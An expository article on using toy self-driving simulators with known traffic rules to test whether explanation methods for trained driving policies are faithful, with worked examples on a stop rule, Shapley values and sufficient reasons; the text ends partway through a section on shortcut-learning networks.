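# Toy self-driving simulations as tests of explanation methods for networks trained to follow traffic rules

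## Toy driving simulators and the explanations tested in them

A toy driving simulator is a simplified driving world, anything from a grid of road cells to a few simulated streets, whose designer knows its traffic rules and its complete state at every moment. Some researchers who train small driving agents in these simulators also use the agents to test explanation methods, which are procedures that give a reason for an agent's decision. The designer knows what the rules require in each situation and can compare the stated reason with those requirements, which is rarely possible for a car on a public road.

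A simulated car might stop at a junction where the light is red, another car is standing at the line, and traffic is crossing from the left. If an explanation method returns "because the light is red", it may be wrong about why this agent stopped, even though most people would accept the explanation because it matches the traffic rules. The agent's policy (the function, often a neural network, that maps its observations to actions) could have learned to stop behind stationary cars, or whenever something crosses ahead, without using the light. Researchers call such cues shortcuts, meaning that they agree with the rule in the training data but are not part of it.

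Watching a car stop at red lights is also not enough to tell whether it has learned to follow traffic rules. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) retrained Roach, an older driving agent whose reward favoured travelling at the appropriate speed, which is zero at a red light. Lights in their simulator stay red for a long time and turn green only briefly. The policy sometimes learned to stay stopped through the green, because it would earn more easy reward during the next red. Many training runs eventually stopped doing this, but the final policy still slowed down when approaching green lights.

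### From grid cells to recorded streets

Toy driving simulators differ mostly in which parts of driving they leave out. Grid worlds such as GridDrive leave out steering and momentum, and the agent picks a direction and a speed. *Explanation-Aware Experience Replay in Rule-Dense Environments* (Sovrano, Raymond and Prorok, 2021) lays out GridDrive as a grid of 15 by 15 road cells.

The software package highway-env simulates motion and other traffic but, by default, provides no images. Farama Foundation's *Observations* describes the standard input as a table with one row per vehicle, the agent's own car first, and five columns that record whether the vehicle is present and its position and speed along each of two axes. *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (2026) lists the five actions of the highway task as idle, accelerate, decelerate, lane left and lane right. According to Farama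 Foundation's *Environments*, the junction task has no signals, so the red-light question cannot come up there, but questions about right of way can. Farama Foundation's *Road regulation* explains that lanes have priorities, and that when the program predicts a conflict, it sets the yielding car's target speed to zero until the conflict is over. Researchers use the package widely, and *BXRL* (2026) adds a port of its highway task that lets them take derivatives through the simulation, with explanation methods as an intended use.

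CARLA adds camera images, which the agent uses to control steering, throttle and brake. The simulator also provides the exact position of every vehicle and pedestrian, the state of every traffic light and the speed limit. The original version, described in *CARLA* (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017), was built on a commercial game engine and had two towns, with 2.9 and 1.4 kilometres of drivable road. CARLA has grown since, and *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) calls it a standard research platform.

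nuPlan is the least toy-like of these simulators because it starts from real traffic. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) describes its 1,282 hours of human driving, recorded in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. In an open-loop test, the car follows the recording, and the program only compares the policy's proposed path with the human one. In a closed-loop test, the policy's actions move the car and so change what it observes next. The other cars then either repeat their recorded paths or adjust their speed by a simple formula. *NuPlan* (2021), which first described the benchmark, notes that replayed vehicles can drive straight into a car that has left its recorded path, and that the camera views do not change to match the car's new position. *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaces the formula-driven traffic with learned agents that behave more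 like people, but nobody has written down their behaviour as a rule.

nuPlan only partly belongs in this section, as the junction case shows. Its developers inferred the colour of each traffic light from the motion of the cars. They labelled a light green if vehicles were crossing in the direction it controls, and red if vehicles in its approach lane were slowing or standing. "The light is red" and "the cars in that lane have stopped" are therefore nearly the same data, so it will be hard to separate the rule from the shortcut in a test on these recordings. The closed-loop score covers speeding and driving against the traffic, but not running a red light.

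Simulation avoids the expense and danger of crashing real cars. Dosovitskiy and colleagues point out that equipping and operating even one robotic car takes significant money and staff, and that some scenes, such as a child running into the road, are too dangerous to stage. CARLA also reproduces the same behaviour of cars and pedestrians when the experimenter reuses the same random seed. This is probably the largest benefit for testing explanations, because an experimenter who controls the whole state can rerun a junction scene with only the light changed. Realistic simulation can take a lot of computing time, though. Jaeger and colleagues needed a week on eight graphics processors to train on 300 million samples from CARLA.

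### How a traffic rule gets into a policy

Imitation learning trains a network on recorded observations until its output matches what the human driver did. Dosovitskiy and colleagues used about 14 hours of human driving in CARLA, with each image paired with a command such as "turn left at the next intersection". The network learns a traffic rule only as far as the demonstrators obey it. In the simulated experiments in *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning* (2017), the human driver stayed below 60 km/h and tried to avoid collisions, but ignored traffic lights and stop signs. A network trained on those recordings could still stop at a red light now and then, because CARLA's other cars obey the lights and the driver had to avoid hitting them. The explanation "because the light is red" would almost certainly be false for those stops, however often it looked right.

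In reinforcement learning there are no demonstrations. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, gives the outline: at each step the agent observes the state, acts, and receives a number called the reward, and it learns a policy that makes the expected total as large as possible. Farama Foundation's *Rewards* gives the usual form for highway-env:

reward = a × (speed − minimum speed) / (maximum speed − minimum speed) − b × collision

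Here a and b are weights that the designer chooses, and "collision" is 1 after a crash and 0 otherwise. According to Farama Foundation's *Highway*, the highway task also rewards the agent for following the traffic convention of driving on the right. The designers deliberately left safe following distance out of the reward. They expect agents to learn it anyway, since the car in front might brake at any time. This makes explanations harder to grade, because "It slowed down to keep a safe distance" might be true of an agent even though the reward contains no such rule to compare it with.

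Other designs write the rule in. The reward that Jaeger and colleagues propose for each time step is

reward = route completed × p₁ × p₂ × … − T

where the first term is the percentage of the route covered in that step. Each factor p is 1 while the agent respects some soft constraint and smaller when it does not, so that speeding shrinks whatever the agent is earning. Running a red light or hitting something ends the episode, with T equal to 1. An agent that drives through on red therefore loses a point and, what usually matters more, all the route it had left to collect.

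Training in the CARLA simulator may or may not include a red-light rule. In the first CARLA experiments, the reward for reinforcement learning had five terms: speed, progress towards the goal, collision damage, overlap with the sidewalk, and overlap with the opposite lane. None of them concerned traffic lights, and the tests let every agent ignore lights and speed limits.

Some researchers also build in the exceptions that real traffic codes have. In *Informed Reinforcement Learning for Situation-Aware Traffic Rule Exceptions* (2024), part of the reward comes from traffic rules written in a form that a program can apply. The agent first learns to obey all the rules, then meets situations in which it can proceed only by breaking a rule in a controlled way. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (2026) does something similar for highway-env, using logical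 formulas that describe the desired driving behaviour. These agents learn from the rewards that the rules generate, so they can succeed using internal computations that don't resemble the rules.

### What an explanation method returns

In *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving*, Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues (2024) write that explanations of driving systems are wanted by developers looking for faults, users who need to know how far to trust the car, and insurers and regulators who must assign liability after an accident. These explanations vary a good deal in form. The table shows the main kinds, each with an invented output for the car at the junction.

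| Kind | What the method returns | At the junction |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | A score for each input feature or image region | Light 0.7, car ahead 0.2, crossing traffic 0.1 |
| Counterfactual explanation | A small change to the situation that would have changed the decision | "With a green light the car would have driven on" |
| Concept | A property with a human name, read from the network or built into it | "Approaching stopped vehicle" is active |
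| Extracted rule or decision tree | A readable version of the policy, or of part of it | "If the light is red and the line is near, brake" |
| Training experience | Past episodes that resemble or shaped the decision | An earlier episode that ended when the agent drove through on red |
| Written reasoning | Sentences produced along with the action | "The signal ahead is red, so I am slowing down" |

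The outputs can disagree. In the table, the attribution gives the light most of the weight, while the concept is about the stopped car. They also answer different questions. In *Explainability of deep vision-based autonomous driving systems*, Zablocki, Ben-Younes and colleagues (2021) adopt from earlier work the requirement that an explanation answer at least one of three questions: what the main factors in the decision were, whether changing a certain factor would have changed the decision, and why two similar-looking cases came out differently. An attribution identifies the main factors, and a counterfactual shows the effect of a change. Counterfactuals are scarce for reinforcement learning, according to the literature Saulières reviews.

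Sovrano and colleagues use a speeding car to contrast explanations based on rules with explanations based on past cases. A rule-based explanation says that the car gets a penalty for reaching 75 where the limit is 50. A case-based explanation says that the car is in a similar situation to another vehicle that reached 74 and got a penalty. In their work, the learner receives these explanations, but both kinds can also be used to explain a trained agent to people.

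A decision tree can be the policy itself, in which case reading the tree is reading the policy, or it can be fitted afterwards to imitate an opaque network. Saulières lists 10 works of the first kind and 17 of the second. An imitation can go wrong in exactly the situations where the network does something odd. The driving tasks used with such trees can be very small. One in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has three lanes, and the agent earns 1.0 for the right lane, 0.75 for the middle, 0.5 for the left and −1.0 for a crash.

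Written reasoning comes mostly from vision-language-action models, large networks that take images and text and output driving actions. Smaller networks can also contain concepts, as does CW-Net, which researchers have tried on a real car.

### Faithful and plausible

An explanation is faithful if it describes what determined the policy's decision, and plausible if people find it convincing. When a car stops at a red light, "because the light is red" is a plausible explanation, but it is faithful only if the light made the car stop. Zablocki and colleagues warn that explanations produced after the fact may be optimised to persuade users rather than to show how the system works.

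The gap between an explanation and how the network actually decides is easiest to see in written reasoning. *Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (2026) proposes generating the training text from a rule-based planner. The planner chooses the car's path, and a program turns its internal record (active constraints, safety checks and scores) into the sentences that the network learns to produce. These sentences are faithful to the planner, but the trained network may not arrive at its own motion in the same way. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, which researchers can judge from the observed text and actions alone, from mechanistic faithfulness, which requires interventions (deliberate changes made to see whether the decision changes too).

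*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) defines faithfulness as the extent to which an explanation accurately reflects the model's behaviour for a particular input, and shows that accepted measures of it conflict. Two of these measures come from work on text and can also be used at the junction. Sufficiency is the drop in the network's confidence when only the cue named by the explanation remains, and a small drop favours the explanation. Comprehensiveness is the drop when only that cue is removed, and a large drop counts in the explanation's favour.

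Suppose the policy gives stopping a probability of 0.95. With everything but the red light blanked out, the probability is 0.93, so sufficiency is 0.02, which is a very good score for the explanation "the light". With only the light removed and the stopped car still there, the probability is 0.92, so comprehensiveness is 0.03, which is a bad score for the same explanation. Both calculations are correct, because each cue is enough on its own to stop the car. Shanklin and colleagues prove that such measures can also rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, and they argue that the choice of measure has to depend on the use. Sufficiency suits an engineer who wants to know whether the car would stop for a red light at an empty junction. Comprehensiveness is better for checking whether the car also stops for some other reason.

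### PilotNet

Work on explaining driving networks began with real roads rather than toy simulators. In *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers*, Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017) studied PilotNet, a nine-layer NVIDIA network that learned from human drivers to turn front-camera images into steering commands. Their method averages the activity in each convolutional layer, then scales the averages up and multiplies them together from the top layer down to the input, producing a map of the image regions that seem to matter most. On real road images, the map highlighted lane lines, the bases of other cars and, where the road had no markings, parked cars or the grass at the edge.

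The team also intervened on the images by widening the highlighted regions by 30 pixels and shifting them sideways while leaving the rest in place. Over a sample of 200 images, this changed the steering almost as much as shifting the whole image did, while shifting only the background had a much smaller effect. This is decent evidence that the regions controlled the steering, but weaker evidence about which object inside a widened region was responsible.

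The team had no correct answer to compare the map with, because they had designed PilotNet so that no engineer would have to write down the rules of safe steering. They could only judge whether the highlighted features "make sense" to a human, which is a test of plausibility. Some maps highlighted bushes along the road, which the team counted as a subtle feature that engineers would have found hard to anticipate. They may well have been right, but they had no written rule for distinguishing a useful roadside cue from a shortcut.

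## The view that a known traffic rule lets explanations be marked right or wrong

The designer of a toy driving simulator has a written rule to check explanations against, which the PilotNet team did not have for its maps. The rules determine which facts matter in each situation, so a program can derive the reason for the correct action and compare it with the reason an explanation method returns. On this view, the derived reason, or reference explanation, is a usable standard, and a method that contradicts it has made a mistake that anyone can check without asking a panel of people what they find convincing.

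How exactly a rule fixes a reason is easiest to see in a case small enough to work through by hand.

### A stop rule with sixteen situations

Let R be 1 when the light is red, E be 1 when the agent's car is an emergency vehicle, P be 1 when a pedestrian is on the crossing, and B be 1 when another car is parked at the roadside. The rule is

stop if (R and not E) or P

The exception resembles an example in *Culture-Based Explainable Human-Agent Deconfliction* (Raymond, Gunes and Prorok, 2019), where a car that has run a red light still has right of way if it is an emergency vehicle. The parked car is irrelevant to the rule and is included to detect methods that treat it as relevant. Four yes-or-no facts make 16 situations, and the rule requires a stop in 10 of them: the eight with a pedestrian, and the two in which the light is red, there is no pedestrian and the car has no emergency status.

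Take the situation R=1, E=0, P=0, B=1. The car must stop, and there are several ways to give the reason.

One kind of explanation names the facts that force the stop. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) defines a sufficient reason as a set of facts that, when fixed, guarantees the same decision whatever the other facts are. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, also require that no fact can be dropped from the set. If R=1 (the light is red) and E=0 (the car is not an emergency vehicle) are fixed, the car must stop whether or not there is a pedestrian or a parked car. If E is not fixed, the car might be an ambulance, which may drive on when the crossing is clear. If R is not fixed, the light might be green. So {R=1, E=0} is a minimal sufficient reason, and it is the only one because neither an empty crossing nor a parked car forces a stop. Under this rule, "because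 the light is red" is an incomplete explanation because it leaves out E=0.

An explanation can also name the changes that would have let the car go. Turning the light green or making the car an emergency vehicle would have done so, but putting a pedestrian on the crossing or removing the parked car would not. Marques-Silva and Huang call the smallest such sets of changes contrastive explanations, and they draw on an earlier proof that contrastive explanations and minimal sufficient reasons determine each other. Each minimal sufficient reason is a smallest set that overlaps with every contrastive explanation. Here, {R, E} is the smallest set that overlaps with both {R} and {E}.

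Attribution methods instead give each fact a score, and many of them estimate Shapley values, which game theory uses to divide a payoff among players. Here the players are the facts, and the payoff is the rule's output in this situation (1 for stop, 0 for go) minus its average output over all situations. The first step is to calculate the average output when only some of the facts are known, with all situations equally likely.

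| Facts known | Average output |
|---|---|
| None | 5/8 |
| R=1 | 3/4 |
| E=0 | 3/4 |
| P=0 | 1/4 |
| R=1, E=0 | 1 |
| R=1, P=0 | 1/2 |
| E=0, P=0 | 1/2 |
| R=1, E=0, P=0 | 1 |

Learning B never changes these averages, so B scores 0 and can be left out of the remaining sums. The other three facts can be learned in six orders, and a fact's Shapley value is the average change in output when it is learned, taken across these orders.

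R comes first in two of the orders, raising the average from 5/8 to 3/4. It comes second in two others, once after E and once after P, and adds 1/4 each time. In the last two orders it comes third and adds 1/2.

R = (1/8 + 1/8 + 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/2 + 1/2) / 6 = 7/24

E has the same averages as R, so it also scores 7/24. Adding P first lowers the average from 5/8 to 1/4, adding it after R or E alone lowers the average by 1/4, and adding it last changes nothing.

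P = (−3/8 − 3/8 − 1/4 − 1/4 + 0 + 0) / 6 = −5/24

The scores add up to 3/8, which is the distance from the baseline of 5/8 to the actual output of 1.

### Why the pedestrian counts in one answer and not another

P appears in no minimal sufficient reason, and changing it alone would not have let the car go. Yet its Shapley value, −5/24, is about 70 per cent of the size of R's. The value is correct, because learning that the crossing is empty makes a stop less likely. A Shapley value measures how a fact moved the expected decision, while a sufficient reason identifies the facts that forced the decision.

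Marques-Silva and Huang regard the difference as a defect in Shapley values. They call a feature irrelevant to a prediction if it appears in no minimal sufficient reason, and they checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no inputs. In 99.67 per cent of the functions, some irrelevant feature gets a nonzero score in at least one situation, as P does at the junction. In 61.72 per cent, an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one, and in 11.90 per cent, a relevant feature scores exactly zero. In their main example, the only irrelevant feature has the largest score in absolute value, 0.17 compared with 0.12 for each of the others. They conclude that Shapley values are fundamentally flawed for explanation, and *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) warns that these values should be expected to mislead decision makers.

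The counts are exact, but the verdict follows only if "importance" means being part of what forced the decision. These scores are unsuitable for an engineer who wants to measure importance in that sense. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) suggests other measures, also derived from the Shapley value, that may avoid the problem. A simple fix is to keep the formula but change the payoff, so that a set of known facts is worth 1 if it forces the stop and 0 otherwise. R and E then score 1/2 each, and P and B score 0.

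Shapley values also depend on how often each traffic situation is assumed to occur, which the rule does not specify. The calculation above assumes that a pedestrian is on the crossing half the time. If a pedestrian is there in only one situation out of fifty, P's score shrinks to −1/120, although the rule and the scene are unchanged. The sufficient reason stays the same. Anyone who marks attributions against Shapley values therefore has to state the assumed frequencies and should make sure that the method under test uses the same ones.

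A known traffic rule still gives a standard for marking explanations. But it gives one correct answer per question, so an examiner has to know which question a method is meant to answer before marking its explanation.

### Turning the reference into a mark

For the situation R=1, E=0, P=0, B=1, a program could mark the main kinds of output like this.

| Output | Reference | How to mark it |
|---|---|---|
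| Rule or set of facts | R=1 and E=0 | Fix the stated facts, vary the others, and count how often the rule still requires a stop. Then look for facts that can be dropped. |
| Counterfactual explanation | Green light, or emergency status | Make the change and see whether the rule now allows the car to go. Then look for unnecessary changes. |
| Attribution | 7/24, 7/24, −5/24, 0 for a method that estimates Shapley values | Measure how far the two lists of scores are apart. |
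| Concept | "Red light" active, "pedestrian" inactive | Compare with the simulator's own state. |
| Training experience | Earlier stops with the same reason | Compare the reasons that the ruleset gives for the earlier episodes. |
| Written reasoning | The light is red and the car has no emergency status | Extract the facts, check that they are true, then mark them as a set of facts. |

An explanation can also be partly right. The car stops in six of the eight situations with a red light, so a lenient examiner could give "because the light is red" a mark of 0.75. "The light is red, the car has no emergency status and another car is parked nearby" guarantees a stop, but it doesn't need to mention the parked car. A counterfactual that turns the light green and removes the parked car would prevent the stop, but removing the parked car is unnecessary.

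*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) evaluates attributions with several measures borrowed from research on where people look in images. The simplest adds up, across all features, the smaller of the method's score and the reference score. If both lists contain no negative scores and each sums to 1, a perfect match gets 1. At the junction, this means ignoring the minus sign on P and rescaling the reference to 7/19, 7/19, 5/19 and 0. A method that splits its weight evenly between R and E then gets 14/19, or 0.74. The same output would get 1 against a reference that credits only the facts whose change would have let the car go.

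Facts about what is absent have to be tested differently. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues calculate the true importance of a part of an image as the model's output with the part minus its output without it. If an examiner used this method on the stop rule, removing the red light would change stop to go and removing the parked car would change nothing, and both results would be correct. But there is no emergency status to remove, so E would score zero even though it is half of the sufficient reason. The examiner has to change E to 1 instead.

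*XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) includes a test for cases like this, in which a zero carries information, as a heart rate of zero does. One common method multiplies each input by the output's sensitivity to it, so an input of zero always gets a score of zero. On a network built for the test, this method had a mean squared error of 11.9, while DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients and two estimators of Shapley values had errors of zero.

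A harder problem arises when two conditions in the rule each require the same action. If a pedestrian is on the crossing while the light is red (R=1, E=0, P=1), then {R=1, E=0} and {P=1} are both minimal sufficient reasons for stopping, and no single change lets the car go. A method that returns either reason is right about the rule, but the agent may have used only one of them.

*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, makes the same distinction. According to the review, comparing explanations with a reference attached to the data tests fidelity (its word for faithfulness) if the process that generated the data fixes a single rationale, and plausibility if the reference comes from human judgement. The review lists 119 works that make such comparisons, 50 of them with synthetic data.

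A designer can build a test in which only one rationale applies to each example. *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models* (2026) does this with artificial images composed from 16 visual patterns. Each of the three classes has two rules, each rule uses eight of the patterns, and each image satisfies only its target rule. The test set for explanations has 100 images per class, and for each image a program can check whether the network picked the right class and whether the explanation method picked the right rule. A driving test could similarly leave out scenes with both a red light and a pedestrian, or accept either answer in them. Leaving them out makes marking clearer but removes some of the scenes in which a car has the most reason to stop.

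### Trying a method on the rule itself

A trained agent may have learned a shortcut instead of the rule, in which case an explanation that matches the rule is false of the agent. To test whether an explanation method works at all, researchers can replace the agent with the rule itself. They then apply the method as they would to a network, by inputting situations and recording the resulting decisions. The facts that matter under the rule are now the same facts that determined the decision, so any error in the explanation comes from the method.

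Miró-Nicolau and colleagues separate two meanings of "ground truth" that are usually conflated: the features responsible for the correct label, and the features that actually influence the model's output. When the rule itself is the policy, these are the same features. Lee and colleagues trace generators of such transparent classifiers to work by Guidotti in 2021. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues point out that using the rule as the policy only suits methods that infer importance from inputs and outputs, because there is no internal network activity for other methods to read.

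Lee and colleagues avoid that problem by setting the weights of small networks by hand to compute known functions. Their software can build such a network for any formula made of AND, OR and NOT, including the stop rule. It supplies reference attributions for a plain AND and a plain OR, but not for formulas in general. For those it uses infidelity, a measure that needs no reference. So even when every weight in a network is known, somebody still has to decide what the scores for a mixed rule should measure before they can be marked right or wrong.

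These tests have caught an error in a widely used tool. One of the handcrafted networks has some inputs that cannot affect its prediction, so a good method should give them no credit. DeepLIFT, as implemented in the Captum library, had an average error of 62.9 because Captum applied a normalisation step in the wrong place, departing from the paper that introduced DeepLIFT. When Lee and colleagues followed that paper, the error fell to zero. This is good evidence for the view, because it took a known right answer to reveal a fault in such a popular tool.

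Passing such a test is much weaker evidence about an explanation method than failing it. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that results on handcrafted networks may not carry over to real ones. When they trained ordinary networks on the same tasks, the methods' explanations generally matched the reference less well. They attribute this to the training, since a network that has learned the function imperfectly may no longer fit the reference. A low mark for these networks can therefore mean either that the explanation is wrong or that it correctly describes a network that didn't learn the function properly.

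### GridDrive and GraphDrive

Among driving simulators, GridDrive and GraphDrive have the rules most similar to the stop rule. Sovrano and colleagues designed both so that the experimenter can swap the ruleset without changing the form of the agent's observations and actions. Their rules concern speed limits instead of red lights, but the structure is similar, with some facts setting a limit and others making an exception to it.

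Each of GridDrive's 225 cells is a piece of road with a base type, such as motorway, school road or city, and possibly modifiers for roadworks, accidents or weather. The agent's vehicle has properties too, for example whether it is an emergency, civilian or worker vehicle. Together these determine a strict speed limit for each cell. At every step the agent chooses north, south, east or west and a speed of up to 12. It observes its own properties, those of the neighbouring cells, its coordinates and a map of the cells it has visited. The reward for each step is

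- −1, and the end of the episode, for breaking the speed regulation
- 0 for entering a cell it has already visited
- otherwise the speed, scaled to lie between 0 and 1

The agent gets the most reward by visiting new cells as fast as the rules permit. Roads and vehicle properties are random in each episode, so the agent cannot memorise a safe route.

GraphDrive keeps the speed rules and adds control of the car's steering, up to 45 degrees either way, and acceleration, from −7 to 1 metres per second squared. The roads are lines connecting junctions on a plane. Leaving the road or making a U-turn outside a junction also gives a reward of −1 and ends the episode. In one version, the agent's reward in every frame on a new road is its scaled speed. In the other, sparser version, it gets a reward of 1 when it reaches a new junction and nothing before then.

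Raymond and colleagues call the rulesets cultures. Each culture is an argumentation framework, a set of arguments with arrows that show which argument attacks which. Each argument has a verifier, a small program that checks whether the argument holds in the current situation. Two sides take turns, each using a verified argument that attacks the other side's last one, until one side has no reply. The arrows encode the priorities between rules. In one example, ambulances go before fire engines, and reversing a single arrow puts fire engines first.

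In this format, the stop rule would start from the proposal "I may drive on". Both "the light is red" and "a pedestrian is on the crossing" attack it, and "I am an emergency vehicle" attacks "the light is red". The pedestrian argument also has to attack the emergency argument. Each move must answer the one before, so without that attack, if an ambulance faced both a red light and a pedestrian, the side arguing for the ambulance could win whenever its opponent started with the light.

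In the situation worked through above, one side proposes to drive on, the other replies that the light is red, and the emergency argument fails its check. Raymond and colleagues build explanations from the history of the exchange, and here the only winning move is "the light is red". This explanation omits E=0 from the minimal sufficient reason, {R=1, E=0}, because an exception that does not apply never becomes a move. A strict examiner would therefore mark the ruleset's own explanation as incomplete. Most people would probably give the same short answer, so the examiner needs to decide in advance whether an explanation must mention exceptions that did not apply.

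Sovrano and colleagues define an explainer as a function that takes a list of transitions (state, action, reward and next state) and returns an explanation. The explanation can have almost any form as long as different ones are distinguishable. In practice, as the code accompanying the paper shows, the simulator returns a label with each reward. There are three rulesets:

| Ruleset | Road properties | Vehicle properties | Distinct explanations |
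|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Medium | 5 | 2 | 12 |
| Hard | 9 | 6 | 20 |

If all 15 properties in the Hard ruleset were yes-or-no, there would be 32,768 combinations, few enough for a program to derive sufficient reasons and single changes for any of them, as for the stop rule.

Sovrano and colleagues built the simulators to find out whether explanations help agents learn, not to grade explanation methods, and they report no test of an attribution or a counterfactual against the rulesets. The design would allow such grading with some extra work. The existing labels explain why an agent achieved its reward, not why it chose its speed. If an agent stays under the limit on a school road, the rules can explain its reward, whatever made it slow down. To produce a reference explanation for the action, an examiner would have to use the ruleset to determine what limit applies in the cell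 ahead, which properties set it, and which single change would raise it.

When several explanations fit the same experience, the training method files it under the one with the fewest examples so far. This helps keep rare cases represented during training, but labels used for marking also need to be more detailed, because keeping only one explanation would discard other correct answers.

### What the explanations did for training

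The agents in these experiments learn partly from stored experience. Standard prioritised replay stores past transitions and retrains most often on those the agent predicted worst. Sovrano and colleagues propose explanation-aware experience replay, which first sorts the transitions into clusters by explanation. It then picks a cluster, favouring those with high total prediction error, and picks transitions within it, again favouring those with high error. This keeps rare exceptions, such as a special limit for emergency vehicles in roadworks, in memory even if common situations vastly outnumber them.

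The team sorted experiences into clusters in three ways. "How" clusters separate experiences that went better than the recent average from those that went worse, which requires no knowledge of the rules. "Why" clusters use the labels from the ruleset, and "how and why" clusters combine the two. All agents trained for 40 million steps. Each score is the median total reward per episode from the best stretch of training.

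| Task and learning algorithm | Standard replay | How | Why | How and why |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GridDrive Easy, DQN | 17.13 | 14.84 | 13.68 | 14.70 |
| GridDrive Medium, DQN | 7.99 | 7.59 | 8.06 | 11.62 |
| GridDrive Hard, DQN | 1.99 | 1.97 | 1.75 | 3.14 |
| GraphDrive Easy, SAC | 65.90 | 79.46 | 138.81 | 141.11 |
| GraphDrive Medium, SAC | 65.78 | 76.61 | 112.16 | 111.40 |
| GraphDrive Hard, SAC | 26.85 | 22.92 | 32.14 | 32.58 |

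With the combined clusters, the GridDrive agent did about 14 per cent worse than the baseline on the Easy ruleset, 45 per cent better on Medium and 58 per cent better on Hard. The paper's text instead gives a loss of 0.4 per cent on Easy and gains of 57 per cent on Medium and 81 per cent on Hard. The accepted, peer-reviewed manuscript has the same mismatch, so the medians in its table are safer to use. The table may also contain an error, because the baseline scores for another learning algorithm, TD3, are identical to the last digit on GraphDrive Easy and Medium, including their ranges.

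The direction of the results is clearer than their size. In GridDrive, explanations helped more as the number of rules grew, but the ruleset's labels alone were not enough. On the Hard ruleset, "why" clusters did slightly worse than no clusters, and only the combination produced a gain. In GraphDrive with frequent rewards, the labels accounted for most of the improvement. With sparse rewards and the Hard ruleset, the team judged that every agent had failed to learn.

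The low scores on GridDrive Hard are a reason for caution when marking explanations. The reward for a new cell is at most 1, so an agent with a median score of 3.14 either broke a rule after a few cells or drove well below top speed. It may not have learned many of the 20 explanations in any form. It makes sense to check first whether the agent's speed complies with the rule, and to mark the cases where it does not separately, because in those cases the reference explanation gives the reason for an action that the agent did not take.

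### Vague terms and long lists of exceptions

Real traffic law is much less tidy than any of these rulesets. Prakken's *On the Problem of Making Autonomous Vehicles Conform to Traffic Law* identifies several difficulties in the Dutch traffic regulations. Drivers must keep right "as much as possible". They must stop at a yellow light unless they are too close to reasonably do so. A general ban on causing danger or impeding traffic creates an unwritten exception to all the detailed rules. Police in California stopped a self-driving Google car under a similar rule for holding up traffic at 24 miles per hour in a 35 zone. Drivers also sometimes do what is illegal but socially acceptable, such as crossing a forbidden line to pass a stationary vehicle when nothing is coming.

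Putting such rules into code is hard even when their meaning is fairly settled. In *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026) collected 20 rules that German courts had derived from a single road marking, the solid white line. They asked a language model, GPT-4.1, to translate the rules into Prolog, a logic programming language. The best prompt got 15 of the 20 right, and the two simpler approaches got 12 and 11. Newer models would probably do better, but part of the difficulty is in the rules. One rule forbids drivers on a road with a solid white line from using the oncoming lane to overtake. Its Prolog version needs seven conditions, including some that a human reader assumes without noticing, such as that the two lanes are next to each other and that both vehicles start in the same lane.

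The first reply to this objection is that marking requires a ruleset, which doesn't have to be the law of any country. An explanation method that cannot recover the reason for a strict speed limit is unlikely to do better with a rule that includes the words "as much as possible". Despite his list of examples, Prakken concludes that the regulations are mostly concrete, because people need to coordinate quickly and safely on the road. Many conflicts between rules also have explicit solutions: traffic lights take priority over signs about giving way, temporary signs over permanent ones, and police officers' instructions over both signs and rules. An argumentation framework can represent each of these priorities with an arrow. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) surveys other formats, including rulebooks, which rank the rules so that a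 car may cross a line to avoid an obstacle.

The graded rulesets can directly test the effect of exceptions, as opposed to vagueness. An experimenter can run the same explanation method under the Easy, Medium and Hard rulesets and see whether its marks fall as the number of distinct explanations rises from 5 to 12 to 20. If they do, the method or the agent handles exceptions badly, and the GridDrive scores make the agent a serious possibility. To find out which, the experimenter could run the method on the rulesets themselves, with no agent involved. If the marks still fall, the problem is in the method.

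The rulesets do not help with vagueness, since even the Hard one sets a strict limit for every cell. A partial remedy is to mark explanations only in the clear cases of a vague rule, such as the rule that a driver may pass a yellow light when too close to stop. A car travelling at 50 km/h needs about 14 metres to stop if it brakes at 7 metres per second squared, the strongest braking GraphDrive allows, and about 32 metres if it brakes at 3 metres per second squared. "Too close to stop" is therefore the correct reason for driving on when the stop line is 5 metres away, and a wrong one when it is 60 metres away. Between 14 and 32 metres, the answer depends on how hard a driver can reasonably be expected to brake, so an examiner should either leave those scenes out or accept both answers.

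## The view that explanations must be tested against the network, not the rule

A network may have learned a shortcut instead of the traffic rule, so critics of judging explanations by the rule argue that researchers must test explanations on the network itself. To do this, researchers change something in the scene, the network's weights or its training data, and check whether the decision or the explanation changes as it should.

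### A network that reads only the parked car

The stop rule in the previous section requires a stop if (R and not E) or P, where R is a red light, E is emergency status and P is a pedestrian on the crossing. B, a car parked at the roadside, is irrelevant to the rule. Suppose a designer trains two networks using only the eight situations, one for each combination of R, E and P, in which B equals the correct action (1 for stop, 0 for go). A car is then parked at the roadside in the five situations that require a stop, and no car is parked there in the other three.

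One network learns the rule, while the other learns the shortcut "stop if a car is parked at the roadside", which is simpler and fits the training data just as well. The two networks agree in all eight training situations but disagree in the eight that the designer left out, where the shortcut network is always wrong.

In the situation R=1, E=0, P=0, B=1, both networks stop. An explanation that cites the red light and the lack of emergency status gets a perfect score when tested against the rule, but it is true only of the rule network, not the shortcut network. The decision to stop doesn't show which network made it, but changing the scene does.

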